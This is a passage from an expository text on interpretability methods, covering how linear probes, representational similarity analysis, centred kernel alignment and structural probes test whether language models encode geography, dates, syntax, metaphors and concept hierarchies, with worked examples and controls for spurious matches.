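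To produce such features, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on the 1,000 most populous US cities. Given two cities, it had to predict which quadrant one lay in relative to the other (for example, Seattle is north-west of Denver). A network can do this easily by storing coordinates and subtracting them. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network couldn't learn the map from how often cities appeared together. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98.

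They then checked whether the network used these coordinates. When they kept only the directions that carried the coordinates and averaged out the rest, more than 90% of the dimensions, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed the coordinate directions instead, accuracy fell to 22.4%, close to chance for guessing among four quadrants.

The definition of a value-coding feature needs to include the held-out test. Without it, the definition also covers the towns represented by one-hot vectors, because a linear probe recovers their positions from those vectors without error.

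Presence-coding features can have structure too, if arranging them helps the network fit its training data. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on records of which common words occur together in passages of text. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and when the network compressed its input enough, the twelve months formed a circle. As they gave the network more dimensions, the directions for the months moved towards right angles to one another and the circle disappeared, although Roman numerals stayed in order for longer.

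In a simpler version with twelve features and up to twelve dimensions, the twelve-dimensional network learned one direction per feature, which is the one-hot code again. It reconstructed its input almost perfectly, but its weights no longer contained the circle in the data. So features can become easier to decode as the relations among them disappear.

### Locations and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether locations and dates can be decoded from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. They assembled six sets of names, including 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, and fitted ridge probes to the activations for each set. The table gives their results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

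| Items | R² of linear probe | Proximity error, familiar groups | Proximity error, group held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places (held out by country) | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places (by state) | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places (by borough) | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (by century) | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books (by decade) | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
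| News headlines (by year) | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

A more flexible probe with a hidden layer hardly did better. Its R² was 0.926 for world places, and it scored slightly lower than the linear probe on three of the other sets. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones. Within each model, scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, but putting random words before the name lowered the scores.

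Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out the main weakness of probing. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each country, and the directions of these features are nearly at right angles. A probe can then place every city at the centre of its country by weighting each feature by that country's latitude. The model would represent only which country a city is in, and the countries' locations would come from the probe. Testing the probe on new cities wouldn't reveal the problem as long as their countries appeared in its training data.

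They therefore held out whole groups, such as countries or centuries, and measured each place's *proximity error*, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. A random probe scores 0.5. For world places the error more than doubled, to 0.164, but stayed far below chance. The probes tended to put held-out countries in the right direction relative to other places but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They acknowledged that the model might instead have yes-or-no features for regions that cross national borders, which would also help the probe place a held-out country.

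Decoding generalized much better for dates, with an error of 0.119 for held-out centuries. But this is an easier test than placing D from A, B and C, because most held-out centuries have training data on both sides.

They also found individual neurons whose responses tracked location or date, which is harder to attribute to the probe. If a neuron combines country features with weights that follow latitude, the model, not the experimenter, has put the countries in order. Some of the match comes from selection, because they found these neurons by searching for ones that resembled the probe's direction, but nobody trained the neurons on coordinates.

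### The same probes on word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well the same probes perform without a language model. He replaced the activations with static embeddings, which are derived from counts or predictions of which words appear near each other, and averaged the word vectors for names with several words. He used Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, with the same training and test split.

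Three sets of word vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, or about half of the variance. The Llama-2 models had scored 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.84. Barenholtz then used his own probes on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Pythia-2.8B to examine what the language models' advantage consists of.

Most of the language models' gain over the word vectors comes from what the models do with a name in later layers. Simply combining the tokens of a name explains little of the gain, since averaging the models' own input vectors over all the tokens gave only 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as the word vectors.

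Barenholtz tested how well a probe could score from group membership alone by using *oracles*, which are predictors given part of the answer. The country oracle receives each place's true country and predicts the average position of that country's training places. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model's. The century oracle for historical figures scored 1.00 after rounding. A probe can therefore reach any of the published scores without ordering any two cities within a country correctly.

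The oracles use the countries' true average positions, which amount to a map of the countries. A model might contain such a map, so the oracles don't show that the models represent only countries. But the R² can't show whether the map came from the model or the probe.

**Order within countries.** Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted positions and correlated the remainders. Predictions based only on country would score 0. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, no representation scored above 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that the language models are better mostly at coarse sorting.

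A further analysis showed that the activations contained more local order than the original probe had detected. He removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country labels, and fitted a new probe to what was left. Its overall R² was about 0.01, as expected, but for Llama-2-7B the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Nearly all of the variance lies between countries, so fitting the original probe presumably sacrificed accuracy within them.

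Some of this order is also present in word vectors. When Barenholtz removed the part that a linear map could predict from them, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of the local order remained, which suggests that the models have learned more geography than averaged word vectors contain. For historical figures, the correlation within centuries was already low, and it fell from 0.13 to 0.03.

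**Entity vectors.** Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. The table compares the representations on the items that have such a vector. Where a cell has two values, they are for latitude and longitude.

| Representation | R², places | Correlation within countries | Median error, places | R², year of death |
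|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on places, but Pythia's median error is less than half that of the entity vectors. On year of death, the entity vectors come close to Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz acknowledges that they have two advantages. A language model has to work out which place a name refers to, whereas the experimenter picks the vector for the right place. The vectors and the datasets also both come from Wikipedia.

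A held-out country usually still has neighbours in the training data. Barenholtz removed these too by holding out each of five continents in turn, and every representation then had a negative R². The word vectors and language models scored between −0.94 and −0.22, and the entity vectors scored −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. When he held out blocks of death years, Llama-2-7B scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors he tested scored below zero.

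The probes did less badly than the negative scores suggest. R² compares a probe's errors with those from guessing the mean of all the places, including the held-out ones. A probe that ignored the activations and guessed the mean of the training continents, as the probe for the four towns did with D, would also score below zero, because leaving a continent out moves the mean away from it. Compared with the same kind of guess, the positive scores for death years are a modest success.

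In the continent test, a linear rule fitted to four continents fails on the fifth. This is evidence against a single direction for latitude that works everywhere, at least in these two models, but weaker evidence against a map of some other form. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that models locate each place relative to nearby reference points, on a mesh with several levels of detail. Such a model could represent the right neighbours for every city and still fail the test.

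Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy and success on held-out items can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words, and his evidence supports this. He doesn't claim that language models lack world models. The word vectors may preserve some geography, since places near each other tend to appear in similar texts, so the comparison is about where structure comes from as well as whether it exists. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and he notes that bigger models might do better on held-out continents and periods.

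### Detectors and structural representations

Philosophers similarly disagree about what makes an internal state a representation. A *detector* is a state that reliably occurs under some condition and triggers a suitable response. William Ramsey argued that detectors are merely links in a causal chain and don't represent anything. A *structural representation*, such as a map, works because relations among its parts match relations among the things it represents. By these definitions, the one-hot code for the towns is a set of four detectors.

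Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) report in *Structural representations* that Alex Morgan has argued that the division between detectors and structural representations fails. The standard example of a detector is the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms and switches the heating on or off. The strip's possible shapes are ordered in the same way as the temperatures that cause them, so the shape for 33 °C is closer to the shape for 34 °C than to the shape for 17 °C. The thermostat therefore appears to contain a structural representation, and the same reasoning would apply to any detector with ordered states.

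Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the thermostat does not depend on this order. The strip could be altered so that its shape at 33 °C was closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat would work as before, as long as the strip still took that shape only at 33 °C and the shape still put the furnace in the right state. But a traveller using a map rearranged in this way would get lost.

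Their example works only if the switch responds separately to each shape of the altered strip, however. In a simple thermostat, the strip closes a contact when it bends past some point, so a strip whose shape at 33 °C resembled its shape at 17 °C could turn the heating on at 33 °C. Whether the order matters therefore depends on the switch as well as the strip.

The second difference they give is that the environment controls a detector but not a structural representation. Someone who knows a route turns left when she sees the church, whereas someone using satellite navigation acts on what happens inside the device, which can also plan a trip for next week or a route nobody will ever take. A thermostat's strip can't simulate tomorrow's temperatures. Decoding locations from place names doesn't test for this ability, because each input contains the name of the place.

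In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley argues that structural representations are analog representations, and describes liquid thermometers as typically one-dimensional examples. Other philosophers hold that detectors and structural representations differ only in degree. This seems right if correspondence means a mapping that preserves relations. A single direction that follows latitude has a little structure, as a thermometer does, while four one-hot detectors have none beyond distinguishing the towns.

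Decoding this structure does not show that the network depends on it. Prieto and colleagues' network did depend on it, because it compared cities by their coordinates. But the part of an activation that a probe reads may have little effect on the output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed features in the model Gemma-2-2B that contributed to a probe for toxic language but not to the model's choice of the next token. The average probe score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the predicted token never changed. When they removed features that contributed to both, the token changed in 38% of cases, so the model may still use some of what the probe detects.

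### Designs that test relations

The choice of held-out items determines which simple codes could pass a test without preserving the map.

| What the experimenter holds out | A code that can pass without a map |
|---|---|
| Sentences about familiar cities | One unit per city |
| Cities in familiar countries | One unit per country |
| Whole countries | Units for larger regions that cross borders |
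| Whole continents | None of these, though some real maps would also fail |

So even a high R² for new cities in countries the probe was trained on is weak evidence about the layout of the countries. Scores within countries are more informative, because a code for country membership can't raise them. It is best to remove the country labels' contribution before fitting a new probe, since Barenholtz's results show that a probe for the whole world can miss much of the local order. An experimenter can check the result by shuffling cities' positions within each country and refitting the probe, as in the control that shuffled labels among states at the same position.

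A different control would test the layout of the countries. The experimenter could move each country to another country's location, keeping its cities in the same arrangement around the new centre, and train a probe on the scrambled map. If the activations contain only country membership, the probe should do about as well on the scrambled map as on the real one. But a model with a real map might also contain country labels, which a probe with thousands of weights could use to fit either map, so the comparison would work better with a restricted probe.

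Gurnee and Tegmark built such probes by reducing the activations to their main directions of variation, which left the probes with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. As they allowed more directions, the predictions' rank order became accurate well before their values did. This fits their view that the model represents some geography and that the probe needs its other weights to convert it into degrees. The result doesn't rule out features for regions, because those could also be among the main directions.

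Training a probe on relations instead of coordinates doesn't necessarily test structure either. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, gave language models sentences containing two words and trained probes to classify how the words were related. No words appeared in both the training and test sets. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe correctly classified 98% of antonym pairs but only 74% of synonym pairs. This is good evidence that the model computes something about the relation when both words are present. But the relation here is a feature of a single activation computed from the whole sentence. The model could have a detector for antonym pairs without placing its separate activations for "happy" and "sad" in any consistent relation.

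A probe that predicts the coordinates of cities in countries it wasn't trained on provides evidence of relations among the activations for different cities, but only of their order along two directions. Testing whether neighbouring cities are close in the full activation space requires measuring the distances between cities' activations and computing their rank correlation with distances on the map.

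## Comparing distances inside the model with distances in the domain

Shepard's criterion concerns relations among internal states, so the most direct test measures those relations and compares them with relations in the domain. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced under that name in 2008, compares distances between internal states with distances in the domain. RSA fits nothing to the activations, so a match can't come from a probe. A match may still have an uninteresting cause, and RSA can miss structure that the network uses.

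### RSA on the four towns

An experimenter first chooses a set of items. Suppose they are the towns A, B, C and D, at 0, 1, 3 and 7 kilometres along a road, and a network represents them by the activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 2.5) and (0, 4). She then makes one table of the distances between the towns and another of the distances between their activations. Each table contains every distance twice, above and below the diagonal, so she keeps only the upper triangle, which has n(n − 1)/2 entries for n items.

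| Pair | Road distance (km) | Rank | Distance between activations | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B–C | 2 | 2 | 2.69 | 3 |
| A–C | 3 | 3 | 3.20 | 4 |
| C–D | 4 | 4 | 2.50 | 2 |
| B–D | 6 | 5 | 4.12 | 6 |
| A–D | 7 | 6 | 4.00 | 5 |

Next she correlates the ranks. When there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of distances and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Half of that 8 comes from C and D, whose activations are closer together than those of B and C even though the towns are twice as far apart.

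She can't look up the significance of 0.77 in a standard table, because the six distances are not independent. Moving one town changes three of them. Instead, she shuffles the four labels on the activations, rebuilds the table and recomputes ρ for each of the 24 possible orders. The values of ρ range from −0.60 to 0.77, with a mean of zero. Two orders reach 0.77, the correct one and the one that swaps A and B, so p = 2/24, or about 0.08.

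With four towns, p cannot fall below 1/24, or about 0.04, even for a perfect match, because the correct order is always one of the 24 possible orders. The minimum is 1/120 with five towns and less than one in three million with ten. A test with very few items is therefore weak, however well the network does.

RSA detects no order in the one-hot code, although a linear probe could decode it. Every pair of activations is √2 apart, so all six distances have the same rank and the correlation is undefined.

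The experimenter also has to choose a measure of distance between activations, and the choice can determine the result. Many researchers use *cosine distance*, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. In the network whose single unit holds half of each town's position, straight-line distances match the road perfectly. But the activations for B, C and D point the same way, so the cosine distances between them are zero. A's activation is zero, so it has no direction.

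### Centred kernel alignment

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares inner products instead of distances. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) to compare neural networks with one another, but one side can also be a description of the domain. Let X be a table of activations with a row for each item, let Y be the table for the other side, and subtract each column's mean. Then

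CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotations and uniform rescaling, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes, but other invertible linear maps can change it.

CKA uses magnitudes rather than ranks, so a few extreme items can dominate it. In the road positions, D alone accounts for 63% of the squared deviation from the mean. CKA can also be well above zero when a code carries no information about the distances. The activations in the table above score 0.90 against the road positions, but the one-hot code scores 0.58, and it would score the same against any four positions on a line that are not all equal. Shuffling the labels would reveal the problem, because the one-hot code gets the same score for every order.

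Cowley and colleagues preferred ranks for a related reason. They cite evidence that the sizes of cosine distances between far-apart concepts stop tracking differences in meaning, although the order of those distances still does.

### Learning which directions count

An activation carries much more information than the relation under test, so distances between whole activation vectors may reflect that relation poorly. Researchers can instead learn a distance that uses only some directions, as Hewitt and Manning (2019) did for grammar in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*.

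A parse tree links the words of a sentence by their grammatical dependencies. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's own account of the work, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In the parse tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links from it, although "store" comes right before "was" in the sentence.

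The *structural probe* is a matrix B that maps activations to a smaller space. If h_i and h_j are the activations for two words, the learned squared distance between them is

d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² = (h_i − h_j)ᵀBᵀB(h_i − h_j).

Training chooses the B that minimises the average of |d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)²| over pairs of words in human-parsed sentences, where d_T is the tree distance. Squared distances can match tree distances exactly if every link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. Two words separated by three links are then √3 apart, and squaring gives 3.

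The experimenter recovers a tree by joining the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. Hewitt and Manning found that suitable maps existed for ELMo and for BERT, another 2018 language model, but not for baselines such as ELMo's initial word vectors, which don't depend on context. Researchers still use the method. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), for example, fits a 64-dimensional structural probe at each layer of current models.

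A learned distance may itself supply the structure being tested for. If the towns have a one-hot code and B is the single row (0, 1, 3, 7), the learned distance between any two towns equals the road distance, and ρ rises from undefined to 1. The numbers in B, like the linear probe's weights, come from the map. Learning a metric therefore turns RSA back into a kind of probing, so it needs the same held-out items and controls. The experimenter should also report the scores for the raw distances beside those for the learned ones.

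*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) made that last comparison for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Structural probes recovered grammatical links far more accurately than raw distances did, but their accuracy depended heavily on how far apart the two words were. When adverbs pushed a verb three words away from its subject, accuracy on that link fell by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the noun next to the verb caused the probes to make errors. For the most deeply nested links, the probes did no better than raw distances.

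So the probes partly relied on a correlate of tree distance, because linked words are often next to each other. Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested whether the probes did better on predictable words. They found almost no effect, which suggests that the probes don't merely pick up which words tend to go together. But Diego-Simón and colleagues also cite Maudslay and Cotterell, who found that structural probes do not generalise to sentences of invented words.

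Comparing rival shapes is another safeguard. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave language models short stories in which three people each did something on a different date. For each hypothesized shape, such as a line, a circle or separate clusters, they calculated the distances it would produce between dates. They then learned a linear projection to three dimensions to match those distances and measured the remaining error on held-out examples. The projection is equally flexible for every shape, so its flexibility alone can't explain why one fits better, though some shapes may still be easier to fit.

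A circle fitted the dates best in each of three small models when the question was who acted first, but clusters fitted best when the question was who acted in a certain season. Activations for the same dates can therefore have different relations in different contexts, so a claim about the geometry of dates has to specify the prompt. Tiblias and colleagues warn that the errors for rival shapes are often close, so they used repeated splits and significance tests before preferring one shape.

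### Water, temperature and metaphor

Cowley and colleagues avoided learned maps in the experiment on water words and temperatures. They found a correlation of 0.62, which is hard to interpret without the details of their method.

Each steering vector came from 72 prompts, each with one continuation that expressed the concept and one that did not, and was scaled to length 1. The temperature texts followed fixed templates, such as "The thermometer reads about −20 °C". The water texts described everyday scenes without giving a temperature in figures. A match between the domains therefore couldn't come from texts that mentioned both.

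Cowley and colleagues compared *moves* instead of vectors. A move is the difference between two vectors in the same domain, from colder to warmer, as in "icy water" to "boiling water". Subtracting removes whatever the two concepts have in common, such as being about water. They arranged the 18 water words on three ladders (ice to steam, hail to steam, and icy to boiling water), assigned each word a temperature, and obtained 49 moves. These form 1,176 pairs, each with a cosine distance. If the move from icy to boiling is more like the move from cold to hot than the move from cool to warm, then the step from 1 °C to 100 °C should be more like the step from 8 °C to 55 °C than the step from 15 °C to 35 °C. The 0.62 is the rank correlation over all 1,176 pairs.

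Comparing moves raises the scores that arise by chance, because two moves with a common endpoint resemble each other whatever the concepts are. In a one-hot code, two moves that start from the same item have a cosine of 0.5, and moves with no item in common have a cosine of 0. Two one-hot codes would therefore produce identical tables of moves and a ρ of 1 under every labelling. RSA on the vectors themselves would reveal such codes because their pairwise similarities are all tied, but RSA on moves can reveal them only through the permutation null.

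For the water words, the null distribution had a mean of 0.31, and the true labelling did better than nearly all of the 5,000 shuffles (p ≤ 0.0002). Cowley and colleagues pooled the ladders because a single ladder of six words has only 720 possible orders, so its p-value can't fall below about 0.0014.

The match appeared at all nine layers tested in gemma-2-2b-it. It was already 0.56 at layer 0, the earliest, and peaked at 0.65, so most of it evidently requires little processing by the network. No single direction represented "warmer" even within one domain, since the average cosine between moves was 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius. Corresponding moves in the two domains were nearly at right angles, so a common direction can't account for much of the match.

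They then applied the method to three metaphors. One of them, "argument is war", pairs "attack" with "criticise" and "retreat" with "back down". The training texts used every word literally and excluded phrases such as "attack her argument". They also matched roles across five professions, pairing the doctor, patient and clinic with the lawyer, client and law firm, for example. The table gives the number of layers at which each metaphor's match exceeded its null, in Gemma and in two models with 32 billion parameters. For professions, it gives the number of pairs of professions, out of ten, whose match exceeded its null.

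| Domains | Moves: Gemma / OLMo / Qwen | Vectors themselves: Gemma / OLMo / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Water and °C (9 layers) | 9 / 9 / 9 | 9 / 9 / 9 |
| Importance and size (4 layers) | 4 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 / 4 |
| Argument and war (4 layers) | 4 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 2 |
| Ideas and food (4 layers) | 4 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Professions (10 pairs) | 2 / 2–3 / 2 | 3–4 / 3–5 / 3–5 |

The results for water and importance hold whichever measure is used. The match between argument and war depends on using moves. Cowley and colleagues explain that the analogy is a small part of what these words mean and that subtraction isolates it. This is plausible, but it means that the words' overall arrangement does not show the analogy. The match between ideas and food is fragile. In Gemma at layer 10, it was no longer significant after the researchers removed one pair, "swallow" and "accept", whose vectors did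 not steer the model.

A raw correlation means little on its own. Medicine and real estate had a ρ of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for water and temperature, but the higher correlation was not significant against its null (p = 0.16). Each profession has six roles, so most moves share endpoints with many others. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are also too similar for the method to isolate the roles.

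In the metaphors, corresponding moves had average cosines of 0.07 to 0.25 in Gemma. These are small, but all of them exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffles. The two sides of each metaphor therefore share a pattern of relations, and their corresponding moves also point in slightly similar directions.

Many of the temperature vectors were also poor at steering. At layer 10, only 40% of the Celsius vectors scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. Removing the weakest ones did not change the main result. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the experimenter to specify the pairing in advance and that it can't show whether the model uses the correspondence.

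These scores compare two domains inside one model, so facts about the world enter only when the experimenter pairs items, such as "snow" with −5 °C. The two tables could still match if the model misjudged water words and temperatures in the same way. To test the model against the world, the experimenter would replace one table with an outside measurement, such as differences in degrees. This test could not use cosine distances between moves. Real temperatures lie on a line, so every step from colder to warmer points the same way and all those distances are zero. The experimenter would have to go back to distances between the vectors themselves.

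### Trees of concepts

For hierarchies of concepts, the outside description is a tree. An owl is a bird and a bird is an animal, so the path from "owl" to "bird" is shorter than the path from "owl" to "animal". Researchers usually take the tree from WordNet, a hand-built database that links nouns to more general ones.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) first observed that words close together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often than their separate frequencies would predict. This excess falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in the WordNet tree. For their tree of organisms, the fitted curve drops by about 70% with each additional link.

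They proved that if the excess depends only on tree distance and decreases with it, vectors built from these statistics reproduce the tree from coarse to fine. Apart from a component that depends only on a word's depth in the tree, the direction along which the vectors vary most separates the largest branches, such as plants and animals. Later directions separate birds from fish, and then finer groups.

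To test this, they sampled up to 5,000 fifteen-word trees from WordNet for each starting word. For each k from 1 to 15, they measured the overlap between the k main directions of the real vectors and the k directions the theory predicts. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about k/15 if they are unrelated. It was substantially higher for both word2vec, a set of static embeddings, and the language model Gemma 2B than for shuffled labels.

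The test used Gemma's *unembeddings*, which are the fixed vectors the model uses to score each token as a possible next token. These are weights rather than activations, so the test doesn't cover what the model computes about an owl in a particular sentence. Nava and Wyart also left out words with several meanings.

Park and colleagues had earlier found that the difference between a child concept and its parent is nearly at right angles to the parent's vector. They explained that this would let the model change which animal it represents without changing the fact that it is an animal, because "bird" would equal "animal" plus something perpendicular. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors they constructed from their fitted curve alone, so the geometry isn't evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies.

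Intermediate layers contain hierarchical information about names in context. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied chains such as Cairo, Egypt, Northern Africa, Africa. They approximated the model's computation from child to parent with a linear map and used the map to find a direction for each parent. To test these directions, they assigned each child to the parent whose direction had the largest inner product with the child's representation.

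They fitted the maps on some branches of each tree and tested them on others. For example, they fitted a map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested it on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 0.52 for research topics to 0.93 for organisations, counting only items whose parents the model could identify in a multiple-choice test. The relevant directions formed subspaces of about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. The subspaces for places, people and organisms differed, but items were arranged similarly within them, much as water words and temperatures were arranged similarly to each other.

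This kind of accuracy only requires linking children to the right parents, so it could be high even if the distances between more remote relatives were wrong. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tests the whole tree. The researchers added a taxonomy to the training of two small models, then clustered the models' activations at the last token of each entity's name. The clusters reproduced the tree, including its branches, and two entities' activations were more similar on average when the category they shared was deeper in the tree. The models showed no such tree before they were trained on the taxonomy, so neither the clustering method nor the way the names divide into tokens can explain the result.

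### Other causes of a high score

A significant correlation justifies concluding that, for the items and contexts tested, distances between activations follow distances in the domain more closely than they would under random labels. It doesn't show that the intended relation is responsible, because any property that varies with that relation will also raise the correlation.

Suppose A and B are in one country, C and D are in another, and the network has one unit for each country. Activations are then identical within a country and √2 apart otherwise. The rank correlation between these distances and the road distances is 0.41, although the network doesn't encode where the countries are or where cities are within them. With hundreds of cities, such a code would easily beat a null that shuffles all the labels. As with probes, the solution is to shuffle labels only within countries. The country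 code would then get exactly the same score from every shuffle as from the true labels, so p would be 1.

Cities that are close together also tend to share a language and a climate, and a model may give famous cities similar representations just because they appear in many texts. If an experimenter can choose her items, she can balance these properties, for instance by including neighbouring cities where people speak different languages. Otherwise, she can estimate how much each property contributes to the distances inside the model.

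Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, use a method that does this for sentences. They describe each pair of sentences by a list δ of differences, which records, for example, whether the two have the same tense. They then predict the distance between the activations as

√(δᵀWδ),

where W contains a weight for each feature and for each combination of two features. They choose the weights that give the highest rank correlation with the real distances. To find out how much a feature matters, they shuffle its differences and see how far the correlation falls on held-out sentences.

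A structural probe applies learned weights to the activations, so it can change the distances between them. Jalouzot and colleagues instead weight the features that describe the items, and use them to predict the unaltered distances between activations. They used 7,700 sentences with twelve features, balanced so that the features were largely independent. Across 43 models, the predicted and actual distances had a rank correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers, but only about 0.2 in the shallowest and deepest. For cities, the features could include map distance, country, language and how often each name appears in text. Map distance would then have to improve on predictions made from the other features alone.

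### Matches that a low score can miss

We can add a second unit to the network whose single unit holds half of each town's position. The new unit is 10 for B and D, perhaps because their names are longer, and 0 for A and C. A linear probe can still recover every position perfectly by giving the second unit a weight of zero, but that unit now dominates the distances between activations, and ρ falls from 1 to 0.37. Activations in real networks can also have very large values in a few directions, which may be unrelated to the relation being tested.

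One remedy is to rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Nava and Wyart did this with Gemma's vectors, though their conclusions also held without it. Rescaling can change the order of the distances, so the experimenter should decide beforehand whether to use it. It also magnifies directions that contain only noise.

Even a relation that the network uses may account for little of the variation in its representations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input. The answer to the easy question was a linear function of the input, and the answer to the hard question was a complicated non-linear one. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%,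 although the final step used both in the same way.

This bias can badly distort RSA. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, also found biases from other causes, such as how common a feature was in the training data.

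Part of the explanation is that networks learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other part is that a non-linear feature can have several representations. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of two inputs is on" with one unit for "only the first" and another for "only the second", or with one unit for "at least one" and another for "both", subtracting the second from the first. The first pair of units has the same activations when both inputs are off as when both are on, while the second pair has the same activations for "only the first" as for "only the second". The rank correlation between the two tables of distances is −1, even though the networks compute the same function.

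Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a new measure would solve the problem, because measures that depend less obviously on variance gave similarly biased results. They discuss the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, in which a computer calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it. The encrypted data preserve every relation the calculation needs, but these relations would not show up in the distances between the encrypted numbers. Encrypted calculation is too slow for most practical purposes, and they think similar constraints may push networks towards simpler formats. They also stress that the strong, easy features RSA finds do affect what the network does.

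A low score therefore shows only that the chosen distances, in the chosen layer, do not follow the domain closely. The network may represent the relation in a small subspace, or as an order or a containment rather than a distance, or the test may have too few items to detect it. A low score is stronger evidence that the structure is absent if the experimenter trains a known structure into a copy of the model, as in *Latent Taxonomies*, and the same analysis detects it.

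## Telling the structure of the world from the structure of text

Suppose the distances between a language model's activations for cities closely follow the distances on a map. The model learned only from text, in which people often mention neighbouring cities together, so its activations may follow patterns of word use that themselves follow geography. A permutation null can't distinguish this from a representation of the geography itself, because shuffling the city names destroys the match with both the map and the text.

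### Why months form a circle

In several language models, the activations for the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derived this circle from how often words appear near each other (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026).

The derivation begins with static embeddings. Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j occur near each other. For unrelated words, P_ij equals P_iP_j. The table M records how far each pair departs from this:

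M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than chance predicts. Training a method like word2vec roughly amounts to choosing vectors whose inner products reproduce M. With enough dimensions, M therefore fixes the arrangement of the vectors, apart from rotation. (This simple version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues. Real tables have many, and Karkada and colleagues give a version that allows for them.)

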